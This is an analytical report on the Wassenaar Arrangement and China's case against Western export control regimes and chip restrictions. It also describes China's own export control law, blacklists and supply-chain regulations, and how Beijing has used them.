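# China's critique of the Wassenaar Arrangement and its counter-controls on chip materials

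## What is the Wassenaar Arrangement, and why is China outside it?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an informal group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and control exports of the listed items under their own laws. It dates from 1996, is named after a Dutch town and has a small secretariat in Vienna. Its members include most advanced industrial economies, as well as Russia and India, but not China, the world's largest trader and manufacturer of goods. Chinese officials accuse the United States and its allies of turning such groups into a bloc that keeps technology from China. Since 2020 China has also built its own export controls and applied them to gallium, germanium and other materials that chipmakers need.

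An export control requires a company to get its government's permission, usually a licence, before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Officials consider the item, the buyer and the likely use, and may refuse. Dual-use items are harder to judge than weapons because they have civilian uses but can also help someone develop, produce or use arms. Carmakers, shipyards and armed forces all buy industrial lasers, for example, and advanced chips are also dual-use.

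UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction. Beyond that, governments have wide discretion, and their purposes differ. A 2026 backgrounder by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes export controls from trade sanctions. Export controls traditionally cover all destinations and are meant to stop dangerous weapons from spreading, while sanctions target one state or buyer to change its behaviour. SIPRI also notes that the line between the two has blurred. Much of the quarrel between China and the United States concerns rules that have features of both.

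### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, Western states restricted exports to communist countries, including China, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom had 17 members and operated from 1950 to 31 March 1994, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Its purpose largely disappeared with the Soviet Union. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology, and that November CoCom's members began negotiating a successor. This became the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 33 founding states according to Molnár (2026), *General Debate Statement*, a speech by the head of its secretariat to a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty. Russia, once a target of CoCom, joined the new body.

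The aim changed along with the membership. Brockmann and Héau write in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2024 yearbook, that the founders moved away from using export controls against a specific group of adversaries. Members now try to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use technology anywhere, and they later added the aim of preventing transfers to terrorists. The control lists name goods but do not name target countries.

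The Arrangement has a Munitions List, with 22 categories of items for military use, and a dual-use list, with ten categories that include special materials, electronics, computers and aerospace. Members propose changes, national experts work on the wording during the year, and a plenary meeting adopts the changes, normally in December. Before adding a dual-use item, members are supposed to consider whether buyers can get it from states outside the group, whether governments can control its export in practice, and whether it can be described clearly and objectively. Members also exchange information on arms transfers and on licences they have refused.

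A new entry on the control lists has legal force only once a government writes it into national law, and each government then decides its own licence applications. The EU writes entries into law collectively, through a common list for its member states. Countries outside the group may also copy the lists, which Molnár called a "public good", and the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries.

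Decisions require consensus, so in practice any one of the 42 members can block a new list entry or a new member. NTI says that Wassenaar, unlike CoCom, gives members no veto over list revisions, but it also says that members decide by consensus, which fits events since 2022 better. Members have more freedom in how they use the lists. A government may apply an agreed entry loosely, and it may also control items that appear on no Wassenaar list. The allied chip controls (the limits that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have put on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022) rely on that freedom.

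Three other groups work in much the same way. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Together with Wassenaar, they make up the multilateral export control regimes. Russia belongs to all of them except the Australia Group, while China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

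### China's attempts to join

In the early 2000s China was moving towards these groups. It had joined the Zangger Committee, a smaller body on nuclear exports, in 1997. Zhao (2013), in *Mapping China's Place in Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, treats this as the first time China participated fully in writing international export control rules. In September 2003 the foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, wrote to the chair of the missile regime that China would consider applying, and two rounds of talks followed in February and June 2004. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group that June and applied to the missile regime in September.

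China's application to join the missile control regime failed. Zhao writes that the regime declined it, whereas SIPRI describes it as still pending. Both can be true if members withheld their consensus but never closed the application. The official Chinese account, the State Council Information Office's *China's Export Controls* (2021), mentions the application and five rounds of dialogue about accession but no refusal.

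China held parallel talks with Wassenaar. Zhao dates three rounds of dialogue to April 2004, May 2005 and June 2006, and NTI records further outreach to China in 2008. The State Council Information Office counted five rounds by the end of 2021, covering control principles, control lists and good practice in exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods.

Sources disagree on whether China ever formally applied to join. SIPRI states that China applied to both Wassenaar and the Australia Group. The State Council Information Office used the words "officially applied" only for the missile regime. It reported "communication and exchanges" with Wassenaar and six rounds of consultation with the Australia Group. Zhao, writing much closer to the events, credited China with a "willingness to join" Wassenaar but mentioned no application. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary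 Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members reviewed "the progress of current membership applications" but does not name the applicants. The missile regime application is therefore well documented on both sides, while only SIPRI reports one to Wassenaar. Beijing publicized its missile regime application even though it was unsuccessful, so its silence about a Wassenaar application is some evidence that it never made one. China may well have explored membership without applying, though SIPRI could know of correspondence that neither side has released.

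There is less dispute about why the effort stalled. According to SIPRI, members still worried about China's "proliferation patterns" (what Chinese suppliers were selling and to whom), which then reduced China's own interest in joining. Zhao likewise found Beijing less keen on the remaining regimes after the middle of the decade, and more inclined to stress the role of the United Nations. Members' worries bore directly on Wassenaar's entry conditions, which require a candidate to produce or export arms or related dual-use goods, keep sensitive items from countries whose behaviour causes concern, follow international non-proliferation norms and run fully effective controls. Members judge whether a candidate meets these conditions, and any one of them can block its admission.

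That judgement is partly political. India had long been sceptical of the regimes because it feared they blocked transfers of advanced technology. It has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although NTI lists belonging to the treaty, or acting in line with it, as a condition of entry. President Obama announced American support for Indian membership in November 2010, and Wassenaar admitted India in December 2017, the last state to join.

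China's attitude today is mixed. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that people in China see the group as hostile and humiliating, and that exclusion has spurred the country's drive for self-reliance in defence technology. Chinese diplomats have campaigned at the United Nations against "undue restrictions" on technology. Yet the government also highlighted its work in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its contacts with the other regimes in a white paper on arms control at the end of 2025. SIPRI has suggested that members reconsider China's candidacies, while conceding that this would be very difficult in present conditions.

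### Why the chip controls came from outside Wassenaar

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two members of the Arrangement at war with each other, but members kept revising the control lists. Brockmann's chapter in SIPRI's 2023 yearbook, *The multilateral export control regimes*, counts 105 national proposals in the 2022 review. Members agreed on new entries for supersonic flight technology and certain submarine motors, and updated the controls on high-performance computers. They left proposals on quantum technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) unresolved. In 2023 they added some equipment for producing electronic components, but again reached no agreement on the main emerging technologies.

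It is hard to establish how much of this Russia caused, because members do not publish who objected to what. Brockmann and Héau write that Russia "reportedly" blocked American proposals on quantum technology, citing a public talk by Alan Estevez, then an under secretary at the US Commerce Department. On chipmaking equipment, they cite the Dutch trade minister, who announced national controls in March 2023. The minister intended to propose them to Wassenaar as well, but thought consensus unlikely and a Russian block possible. This was a forecast by a government explaining why it would not wait. By 2026, SIPRI was stating without qualification that Russia uses its position to veto new entries. Brockmann also cautions that the proposals on emerging technology would probably have needed more time whatever the political climate, because it is difficult to write a definition of a fast-moving technology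 that does not quickly go out of date.

Russian obstruction explains the Dutch decision better than the American one. Washington had been tightening limits on chip technology for China since 2018, and its October 2022 rules explicitly targeted China. Wassenaar's lists are not designed to target a single country. Even if Russia had agreed to a new entry, 42 governments would have licensed exports of a type of machine to all buyers, and each could still have approved sales to China. The United States wanted controls closer to CoCom's, which it could get only through its own law and from a few allies that make the equipment.

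The main steps were these:

- **7 October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and of equipment for making them. It did so without prior agreement from its allies.
- **2023:** In January the Netherlands and Japan reached an informal understanding with Washington, whose terms the three governments did not publish. The Dutch announced their equipment controls in March, and Japan brought in its own the same year. In October the United States extended its chip rules to processors that fell just below the 2022 thresholds.
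- **2 December 2024:** The Commerce Department put about 140 more companies, most of them Chinese, on its Entity List, a register of foreign firms to which exporters need a licence to sell. It also claimed authority over some chipmaking equipment from factories outside the United States. China announced its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States the next day.
- **2025:** The Trump administration loosened some controls and tightened others. In July it lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets. In September it extended the Entity List's restrictions to firms that listed companies own by half or more. It later suspended that extension until 9 November 2026.

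Wassenaar's members met in Vienna on 4 and 5 December 2024, two days after the American package, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The United States had not waited for the meeting, and its interest in the group soon fell further. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. By mid-2026 members of Congress from both parties had introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to get partner states to apply American limits to their own exports of chipmaking equipment. Some American observers expect this effort to fail unless the administration resumes negotiations with those partners.

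The published results of the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 do not show that members added the chip controls to the Arrangement. The chair reported that members changed the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer have military significance. Members set their next regular plenary for December 2026.

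The European Commission went further in September 2026, adding chipmaking and chip-testing equipment and some advanced computing chips to the common EU list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update follows the 2025 decisions of three regimes, including Wassenaar, and also includes "additional commitments" that EU states accepted within Wassenaar. Since the plenary chair mentioned no chip items, the new chip entries probably come from those commitments. If so, a group of willing members is using the Arrangement to coordinate controls that the full membership has not adopted. The amended list was to take effect on publication, after the Council and the European Parliament had two months to examine it. Unlike the American rules, it requires a licence to export these goods to any buyer outside the EU, in China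 or elsewhere.

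## What does China object to, and how well do its objections hold?

China set out its case most fully in April 2022, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022). The paper responded to a Chinese resolution, adopted by the UN General Assembly the previous December, that asked all governments for their views on the peaceful use of science and technology. It makes three complaints, which are best judged separately because evidence for one may not support the others. The first is that the multilateral export control regimes admit too few countries and explain too little of what they do. The second is that the United States and its allies are turning those regimes into a new CoCom. The third is that developing countries have a right to acquire technology for peaceful purposes, and that other governments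 may not withhold it without good reason.

### The case in China's own documents

The ministry's argument starts from the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, whose members agreed both to stop the weapons from spreading and to protect each other's right to use the underlying science for civilian purposes. The ministry concluded that countries that enjoy this right should also help others exercise it, and said that "certain countries" fail to do so. It accused them of stretching "catch-all" rules, which let officials stop goods that appear on no control list. It also accused them of blacklisting foreign companies, applying their own law abroad, refusing visas to researchers and cutting off trade in fields such as semiconductors and artificial intelligence. (China has since adopted several of these tools itself.) The ministry said these countries also press their allies to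 copy the limits, and it counted China among the victims.

The ministry treated the regimes much more favorably than these governments. It wrote that all four "play important roles" in non-proliferation, that China and many other countries draw on their lists, and that it was willing to develop relations with Wassenaar. It also cited Wassenaar's founding promise not to be "directed against any state or group of states" or impede genuine civilian trade. So China is accusing some members of betraying the Arrangement, and the ministry urged the other members to stay on high alert.

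Other official documents make the same distinction. In its 2021 white paper on export controls, China's State Council Information Office objected to countries that "abuse multilateral mechanisms" to exclude others, not to the mechanisms themselves. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' short position statement, *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024), encouraged Wassenaar and similar groups to abide by their "technical nature". The State Council Information Office repeated this advice in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), and blamed "a handful of countries" with a "small yard with high fences" mentality. American officials had used that slogan to promise strict but narrow controls.

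China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put this objection most bluntly in its October 2024 *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"*. The ministry accused "a certain country" of openly intending to rebuild CoCom, which it said would lead the existing groups to "a dead end". It did not identify the official or the speech it meant.

China's more modest proposals in 2022 were for the regimes to open themselves to all "interested and eligible" countries, report when they tighten a control, justify the decision and ask outsiders for comment. China also proposed that the General Assembly hold a meeting on peaceful uses every year and a high-level conference every two years, with the option of setting up a group of experts. Its most ambitious proposal was a "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory regime" under the Assembly, which would manage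 a voluntary fund for technical cooperation and host talks on global export control rules and lists.

The ministry did not explain how this universal body would make decisions. This is a serious gap because Wassenaar's 42 members already struggle to agree on new entries, and a universal body would also include the governments whose purchases worry exporters most. When governments debated China's second resolution in November 2022, Canada's delegate rejected the idea of a new non-proliferation system, according to the United Nations press summary *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. China has since put less weight on the proposal for a universal body. In the 2024 working paper, the ministry endorsed universal agreements as a principle of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, but proposed no new institution.

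### Four resolutions at the United Nations

China took its argument to the General Assembly in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The Assembly cannot force anyone to change export controls, so the peaceful uses resolutions matter mostly as a measure of opinion and a start to further talks. In the first three resolutions, according to a SIPRI backgrounder (2024), the Assembly reaffirmed that non-proliferation duties should not hamper cooperation on peaceful uses and noted "with concern" that export controls were creating undue restrictions.

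Between 2022 and 2024 China strengthened its complaint but weakened its demand. The 2022 text said that undue restrictions "persist". The 2024 text said that they were "increasing" and included "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law", a phrase the ministry took from declarations by the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, another coalition of developing countries. China also added that such restrictions were imposed through non-proliferation arrangements. This fits poorly with the working paper, in which the ministry called the aims of the resolution and of the regimes "completely consistent". In 2022 the Assembly had said that the regimes should be "transparent and open to participation by all states", but in 2024 it asked only that they be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". The 2024 text also invites governments to formulate "guiding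 principles as appropriate", but does not specify who would write them or how.

The resolution won 78 votes in 2021, 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, when just over half of the UN's 193 members supported it. Part of the latest rise came from turnout. Of the 15 countries that newly voted in favour in 2024, six had registered no vote in 2022 (Azerbaijan, Cabo Verde, Comoros, Guinea, Somalia and Zambia), seven had abstained (Botswana, Brazil, Colombia, Madagascar, Maldives, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Seychelles) and only two had opposed it (Liberia and Nauru). China also lost four supporters, as Côte d'Ivoire abstained and the Central African Republic, El Salvador and Papua New Guinea registered no vote.

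Brazil's switch is the most interesting because Brazil was then finishing terms as chair of both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Its delegate had told the 2022 meeting that Brazil, as a developing country, favoured any initiative that protects the right to exchange materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Pakistan complained of politically motivated discrimination, and Egypt wanted export controls open to participation by all states. SIPRI concludes that China drew on grievances much wider than its own, and that these perhaps concern national controls and Western sanctions more than the regimes. A vote in favour is therefore weak evidence that a government accepts the charge about a new CoCom.

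The Assembly adopted the resolution for the fourth time on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the resolution had again passed with a high vote, which showed that peaceful use and cooperation had popular support. He also said that the technology gap between rich and poor countries was widening as artificial intelligence advanced, and that abusing export controls to build a "technological iron curtain" was unpopular. *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai, reports that another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had spoken of broad international support after the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text at the end of October. Neither spokesperson gave a vote count, so it is not clear whether support has grown since 2024.

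SIPRI found few if any signs that the resolutions had affected the regimes' substantive work by the end of 2024, and regarded Russia's invasion of Ukraine as far more damaging. In the longer term, it is concerned that countries that backed China or abstained could lose interest in copying the regimes' lists into their own law, as many of them have done, often with Western training.

### Closed doors

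China's strongest complaint is about secrecy, and it can be accepted without accepting the rest of the critique. Wassenaar's control lists are public, but its members do not publish who blocked a proposal or which countries have applied to join. SIPRI also recommends that export control regimes share more of their work and give outsiders more opportunity to contribute.

The objection about membership is harder to judge. In 2022 the Czech delegate, speaking for the EU, replied that the regimes use non-discriminatory criteria to which all states can adhere and make an effort to answer outsiders' questions. This describes the written criteria fairly, but politics also affects how members apply them, as India's admission to Wassenaar suggests. Still, a group of suppliers has reasons to be selective, because one careless member can undo the others' controls and, under a consensus rule, every new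 member gains a veto. The ministry itself concedes that there must be some test of entry when it uses the phrase "interested and eligible".

China also defends a strict test in the one regime it belongs to, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It maintains that the group should take the strengthening of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as its "goal and criterion", which counts against India because India remains outside the treaty. China may be right about the nuclear group, but its position there is hard to reconcile with a general demand for openness.

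### A right to technology

Treaty law supports China's claim of a right to exchange technology for peaceful purposes, but more narrowly than its diplomats suggest. The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties recognise that members may take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. But SIPRI points out that none of them obliges a government to transfer any particular technology, and all set conditions for the importing country. The nuclear treaty, for example, requires a buyer of sensitive technology to have effective safeguards, meaning checks that it does not divert material to weapons.

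None of these treaties deals with advanced chips, either. China therefore needs a broader principle to cover them, and the ministry's working paper argued that the right to peaceful use follows from every state's right to development and is not merely a by-product of non-proliferation duties. This argument is more political than legal. The ministry also accepted that states have the sovereign right to control dual-use items "as necessary", so the remaining dispute is over which controls are undue, and the ministry offered no test for distinguishing those from necessary ones.

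Neither side has much evidence on whether the controls cause harm. The General Assembly's first resolution led to a report by the UN Secretary-General, which the EU, the United States and China all cite in support of their positions. The EU's delegate said in 2022 that the report found no evidence of "excessive or undue" controls. The American delegate said that his side had read every country's contribution and found no example of the non-proliferation system holding back economic development. Britain also saw no convincing evidence. But the Chinese working paper asserts that the report lists "many specific examples" of undue restrictions.

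These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The report collected governments' own views, and by the American count half of those governments disagreed with the resolution's premise. Such a report can include examples of refused goods and cancelled projects without showing that any of them slowed a country's growth. But it was not an impartial inquiry, so it did not clear the regimes either. The Western delegates had better grounds for saying that China had not proved its case than for suggesting that the report had disproved it.

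Western governments have also used figures to defend export controls. According to the Chinese working paper, "a certain country" claims that the controls affect less than one percent of world trade and that officials refuse only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The ministry did not dispute these figures, but replied that the one percent consists of cutting-edge equipment, which poorer countries need to catch up, and that most of the refused applications come from developing countries.

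The reply about cutting-edge equipment is a good one, because a country's whole chip industry may depend on a few machines that account for very little trade. The overall refusal rate can also hide a large effect on one country. If exporters worldwide file 10,000 applications, including 100 for sales to one country, and officials refuse 50 of those 100 and no others, the overall refusal rate is 0.5 percent, but the rate for that country is 50 percent. Exporters who expect a refusal may not apply, and neither rate counts their lost sales. Yet China gave no data for its statement about who receives the refusals. Even if the statement is correct, it does not show that the refusals were wrong, since officials may have had good reason to doubt some of the buyers.

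Some governments go further and argue that export controls help trade. Japan's delegate said in 2022 that rigorous controls build confidence between trading partners, and others have cited studies in which countries that adopt controls also trade more in high technology. This correlation could have other explanations. Countries with large high-tech industries have more reason to adopt controls, and the same pattern would also appear if suppliers rewarded compliant governments with more trade.

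SIPRI takes a middle position, concluding from recent research that supplier restrictions are one of many obstacles to technology transfers and that sanctions often matter more than export controls. The Wassenaar lists are therefore probably not a main cause of technological delay for most developing countries. China's position is different because the allied chip controls single out the most advanced part of its computing industry.

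### Is Wassenaar becoming a new CoCom?

The United States justifies treating China as a special case by pointing to China's strategy of military-civil fusion, which aims to let the armed forces benefit from advances in civilian industry. It argues that it must therefore treat every export to China as a potential transfer to the defence industry. Licensing officers can put little weight on a promise of civilian use if a chip sold to a commercial data centre can end up serving the military.

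The argument has some force, since it is difficult to check what happens to goods inside another country, even with that government's help. But it has no obvious limit. If Chinese policy makes all civilian buyers suspect, no buyer can show that it is legitimate, and the distinction between military and civilian use, on which dual-use controls depend, loses its meaning. American officials have also weakened the security case. SIPRI notes that they have spoken of using export controls, together with subsidies, to stay ahead of other countries in key technologies, which is close to what China accuses them of. The two motives can coexist, and a limit on advanced chips would serve both, so one cannot tell from the text of the rules which weighs more.

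China has also challenged the American chip rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In December 2022 it requested consultations with the United States, the first stage of a dispute, in which the two governments try to settle before the complainant can ask for a panel of adjudicators. When SIPRI described the case two years later, the WTO had not ruled on whether the American rules were lawful. The complaint faces a large obstacle because WTO rules make an exception for measures that protect a member's essential security interests.

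China's charge that it faces a bloc fits the American rules and the understandings with Japan and the Netherlands fairly well. A few rich allies coordinated limits aimed mainly at China and did not publish the terms. Their coordination resembles CoCom only in part, because CoCom's members had a standing committee and common lists, while the three governments have separate rules that differ in scope.

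The objection fits Wassenaar itself poorly. Russia is a member and can block any new entry on the control list, a power CoCom's members would not have given an adversary. Wassenaar's members also do not vote as a bloc on China's resolutions. Russia and South Africa supported all of the first three, India and Mexico abstained each time, and Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against in 2024. The Arrangement as a whole did not adopt the chip controls, and even the EU's new chip entries of 2026, which probably rest on commitments by some Wassenaar members, do not single out China.

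China could fairly reply that it accused Washington of trying to remake the regimes, and that this can be true even if the attempt failed. But the record points more towards the United States bypassing Wassenaar than taking it over. The ministry's warning of a "dead end" may still prove right for a different reason. If the countries that make the most advanced equipment agree on their controls elsewhere, Wassenaar will have less and less to decide. SIPRI reports that Russian vetoes are already driving calls for new ways to adopt controls, a cause the Chinese working paper omits.

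## What legal powers has China built, and against whom has it used them?

China already had many of the legal powers for its own export controls when its foreign ministry complained about other countries' controls in April 2022. The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), which took effect on 1 December 2020, put military, nuclear and dual-use exports under one framework for the first time and allowed the government to retaliate against foreign export controls. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles most dual-use licensing and keeps the main lists of restricted foreign companies.

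### The 2020 Export Control Law

Article 2 of the law covers military products, nuclear items, dual-use items and any other goods, technologies or services that bear on China's "national security and interest" or its international obligations. Dual-use items include anything that adds to "military potential", and technical data count as items too. An export occurs when an item leaves China or when a Chinese person or organisation provides it to a foreigner. An engineer in Shanghai who gives a controlled design to a foreign colleague may therefore need a licence, even if the design never leaves the country.

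Under Article 12, exporters need a licence for everything on a published list. They also need one for unlisted goods if they know or should know, or officials have told them, that the goods could endanger national security or interests, or contribute to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The word "interests" makes this catch-all rule very broad, and the foreign ministry later accused other countries of stretching rules of the same kind. Under Article 13, officials weigh eight factors, including the destination, the buyer, the likely use and the exporter's record. A company can ask for a review of a refusal, but the outcome is final.

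Two further powers let the government move quickly. Article 9 permits temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years, after which officials must end them, extend them or add the items to the permanent list. Article 10 permits export bans, including bans on exports to a single country, company or person. China's December 2024 ban on sending gallium and germanium to the United States was a ban of this kind. The State Council, China's cabinet, must approve the use of either power, and in some cases the Central Military Commission must too.

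Article 18 creates the control list, a register of foreign buyers to which Chinese exporters may not sell dual-use items without special permission. (Official translations also call it the "restricted namelist", and use "control list" for the list of goods.) Buyers can be listed if they break end-use rules, use items for terrorism, or "may endanger national security or interest". If an exporter's illegal business with a listed company is worth 500,000 yuan or more, the fine is 10 to 20 times that value, twice the rate for exporting without a licence.

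The law's last articles cover conduct outside China. Under Article 44, foreign organisations and individuals are liable if they break the law's export control rules and thereby endanger China's security or interests. Article 45 applies the law to re-exports. Article 48 allows China to take countermeasures against any country or region that harms its security or interests "by abusing export control measures". China can therefore use the abuse it complains of in diplomacy as a legal ground for its own export controls. The law does not define abuse, set out a procedure for establishing it or limit the response.

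### One list of goods, and rules that follow them abroad

The 2020 law left many details open, and older regulations for nuclear, missile, biological and chemical goods stayed in force alongside it. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), usually called the Dual-Use Regulations, replaced those regulations on 1 December 2024. Two weeks earlier, China had published its first unified list of dual-use items, according to the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *China's dual-use export control regulations*. SIPRI found that the changes made China's item lists more detailed and brought them closer to Wassenaar's, although China also controls critical materials that the multilateral export control regimes do not.

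Some of the changes restrain officials. MOFCOM must normally decide a licence application within 45 working days, but this excludes time spent on expert advice and site visits, and the limit does not apply to exports important enough to go to the State Council. MOFCOM may also extend a temporary control no more than twice, so such a control can last at most six years.

The regulations also created a watch list for foreign buyers that do not cooperate when MOFCOM tries to verify who is using Chinese goods and for what. The law firm Covington compares it to the American Unverified List in *China promulgates new dual use export control regulations* (2024). China expects more cooperation from foreign companies than it allows from its own. Under Article 38, a Chinese company must report any foreign government's request for an export control inspection and may not accept it without MOFCOM's consent.

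Article 49 gives substance to the law's reach abroad. MOFCOM may require companies outside China to follow Chinese rules when they pass on three types of goods:

- specified dual-use items that originate in China;
- foreign-made dual-use items that contain specified Chinese ones;
- foreign-made dual-use items that someone produced with specified Chinese technology.

A German company that builds a Chinese component into a sensor could therefore need Chinese permission to sell the sensor to a third country. This duty applies only if MOFCOM invokes Article 49. According to SIPRI, the United States was the only other country to claim this power, and China had strongly criticised it for doing so. China used the power on certain critical materials in October 2025, then suspended those rules for a year under a truce with Washington.

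### From exports to supply chains

The State Council went beyond export control with a regulation on industrial and supply-chain security, which took effect on 7 April 2026. Part of it covers domestic preparation, such as stockpiles, early warnings and emergency production. Yicai Global's *China Rolls Out First Rules on Industrial, Supply Chain Security* mentions integrated circuits among the sectors that face technological bottlenecks. The law firm Zhong Lun translated the more contentious part, which concerns foreigners, in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (2026).

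Under Article 14, if a government or international organisation adopts discriminatory restrictions against China in breach of international law, Chinese departments may investigate, and the State Council may restrict trade or charge special fees. Article 15 covers foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese partners or discriminate against them, if this causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. Penalties include bans on trade and investment, and can extend to businesses that the foreign company controls. Everyone in China must carry out the penalties.

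A company whose own government orders it to stop supplying a Chinese customer may face punishment in China if it obeys. Zhong Lun also warns that China could treat moving a production line to Southeast Asia as an interruption of normal transactions. MOFCOM's implementing rules of June 2026 let Chinese companies request an investigation themselves, according to the law firm CMS in *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* (2026). A supplier that has lost a foreign customer could therefore request one.

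Beijing defended the regulation as a response to disruptions caused by "certain economies", not as decoupling, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Industrial, supply chain rule enacted* (2026). A few days later, on 13 April, the State Council issued a companion "blocking" regulation against foreign laws that reach into China. In *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton says it expects the two regulations to conflict with foreign legal requirements.

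### The Unreliable Entity List

The best-known Chinese blacklist, the Unreliable Entities List, has a different legal basis, the laws on foreign trade and national security. MOFCOM announced the list in May 2019 and issued its rules on 19 September 2020, a month before the Export Control Law. The law firm WilmerHale, in *China's MOFCOM Promulgated the Provisions on the Unreliable Entities List* (2020), described the plan as a countermeasure to American export control actions against Chinese companies, Huawei in particular. MOFCOM (2020) denied this, saying that publication was a normal step in its legislative work and that the list targeted no country. The denial is hard to accept in full, because one of the two grounds for listing covers what American suppliers did when Washington restricted sales to Huawei.

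That ground, in MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), covers a foreign company that violates "normal market transaction principles" by stopping normal transactions with a Chinese company or discriminating against it, and causes serious damage as a result. The other ground covers any foreign company that endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests. A group of government departments decides who goes on the list. It may first investigate and hear the company's defence, but it can list the company directly if it considers the facts clear.

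The penalties can be heavier than those of the control list, as this comparison shows.

| List | Grounds | Main effect | Way off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch list | Failure to cooperate with checks on end users and end uses | Individual licences only, with a risk report and no fixed deadline for a decision | Cooperation and a satisfactory check |
| Control list | Breach of end-use rules, possible danger to national security or interests, or terrorist use | Ban or limits on dual-use exports to the company | Application after ending the conduct |
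| Unreliable Entity List | Danger to sovereignty, security or development interests, or discrimination against Chinese companies | Possible bans on trade, investment and entry to China, and fines | Application, or correction by a set deadline |

MOFCOM must remove a company from the Unreliable Entity List if the company corrects its conduct and undoes the consequences by a deadline set in the announcement. The authorities decide whether to set a deadline, and removal is otherwise at their discretion.

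China's control list resembles the US Entity List in restricting what a listed company can buy. SIPRI compares the US list to China's Unreliable Entity List instead, but that list is a less close match. It can stop a company from selling to China or investing there, so it works more like a trade sanction, whereas the US list does not by itself impose equivalent bans. Still, a ban on Chinese components may hurt an arms maker with little business in China more than a ban on investing there.

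### Taiwan, tariffs or chips?

MOFCOM left the list empty until 2023, when it added Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense over arms sales to Taiwan. By SIPRI's count, it designated four companies in 2024 and more than 50 in 2025. In most cases where MOFCOM's reason is available, that reason does not support reading the list as China's response to US chip controls, which were tightening during the surge.

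China most often lists companies over Taiwan, a grievance it would have even without chip controls. In September 2025 MOFCOM listed Saronic Technologies, Aerkomm and Oceaneering International for "military-technical collaboration" with the island, which Beijing regards as its territory. China also listed several Lockheed Martin affiliates and the joint venture behind the Javelin missile over arms sales to Taiwan, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

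A smaller group concerns the treatment of Chinese businesses. MOFCOM investigated PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, in September 2024 over alleged discrimination against products from Xinjiang, and listed it in February 2025. American law restricts imports from Xinjiang because of concerns about forced labour, so PVH faced pressure from both governments.

Tariffs are not a ground for listing, but they help to explain the timing. MOFCOM added 11 American companies on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. China Daily's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some US firms* (2025) reports that in November 2025, after trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, MOFCOM lifted the measures of 4 March and suspended those of 4 April for a year. The relief included an end to restrictions on gene-sequencing machines from the American company Illumina,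 according to MLex's *China to adjust Unreliable Entity List measures on US companies* (2025). This relief came from a trade deal, with no announcement that the companies had changed their conduct. Whatever its original concerns, China was evidently using at least these listings as leverage in trade negotiations.

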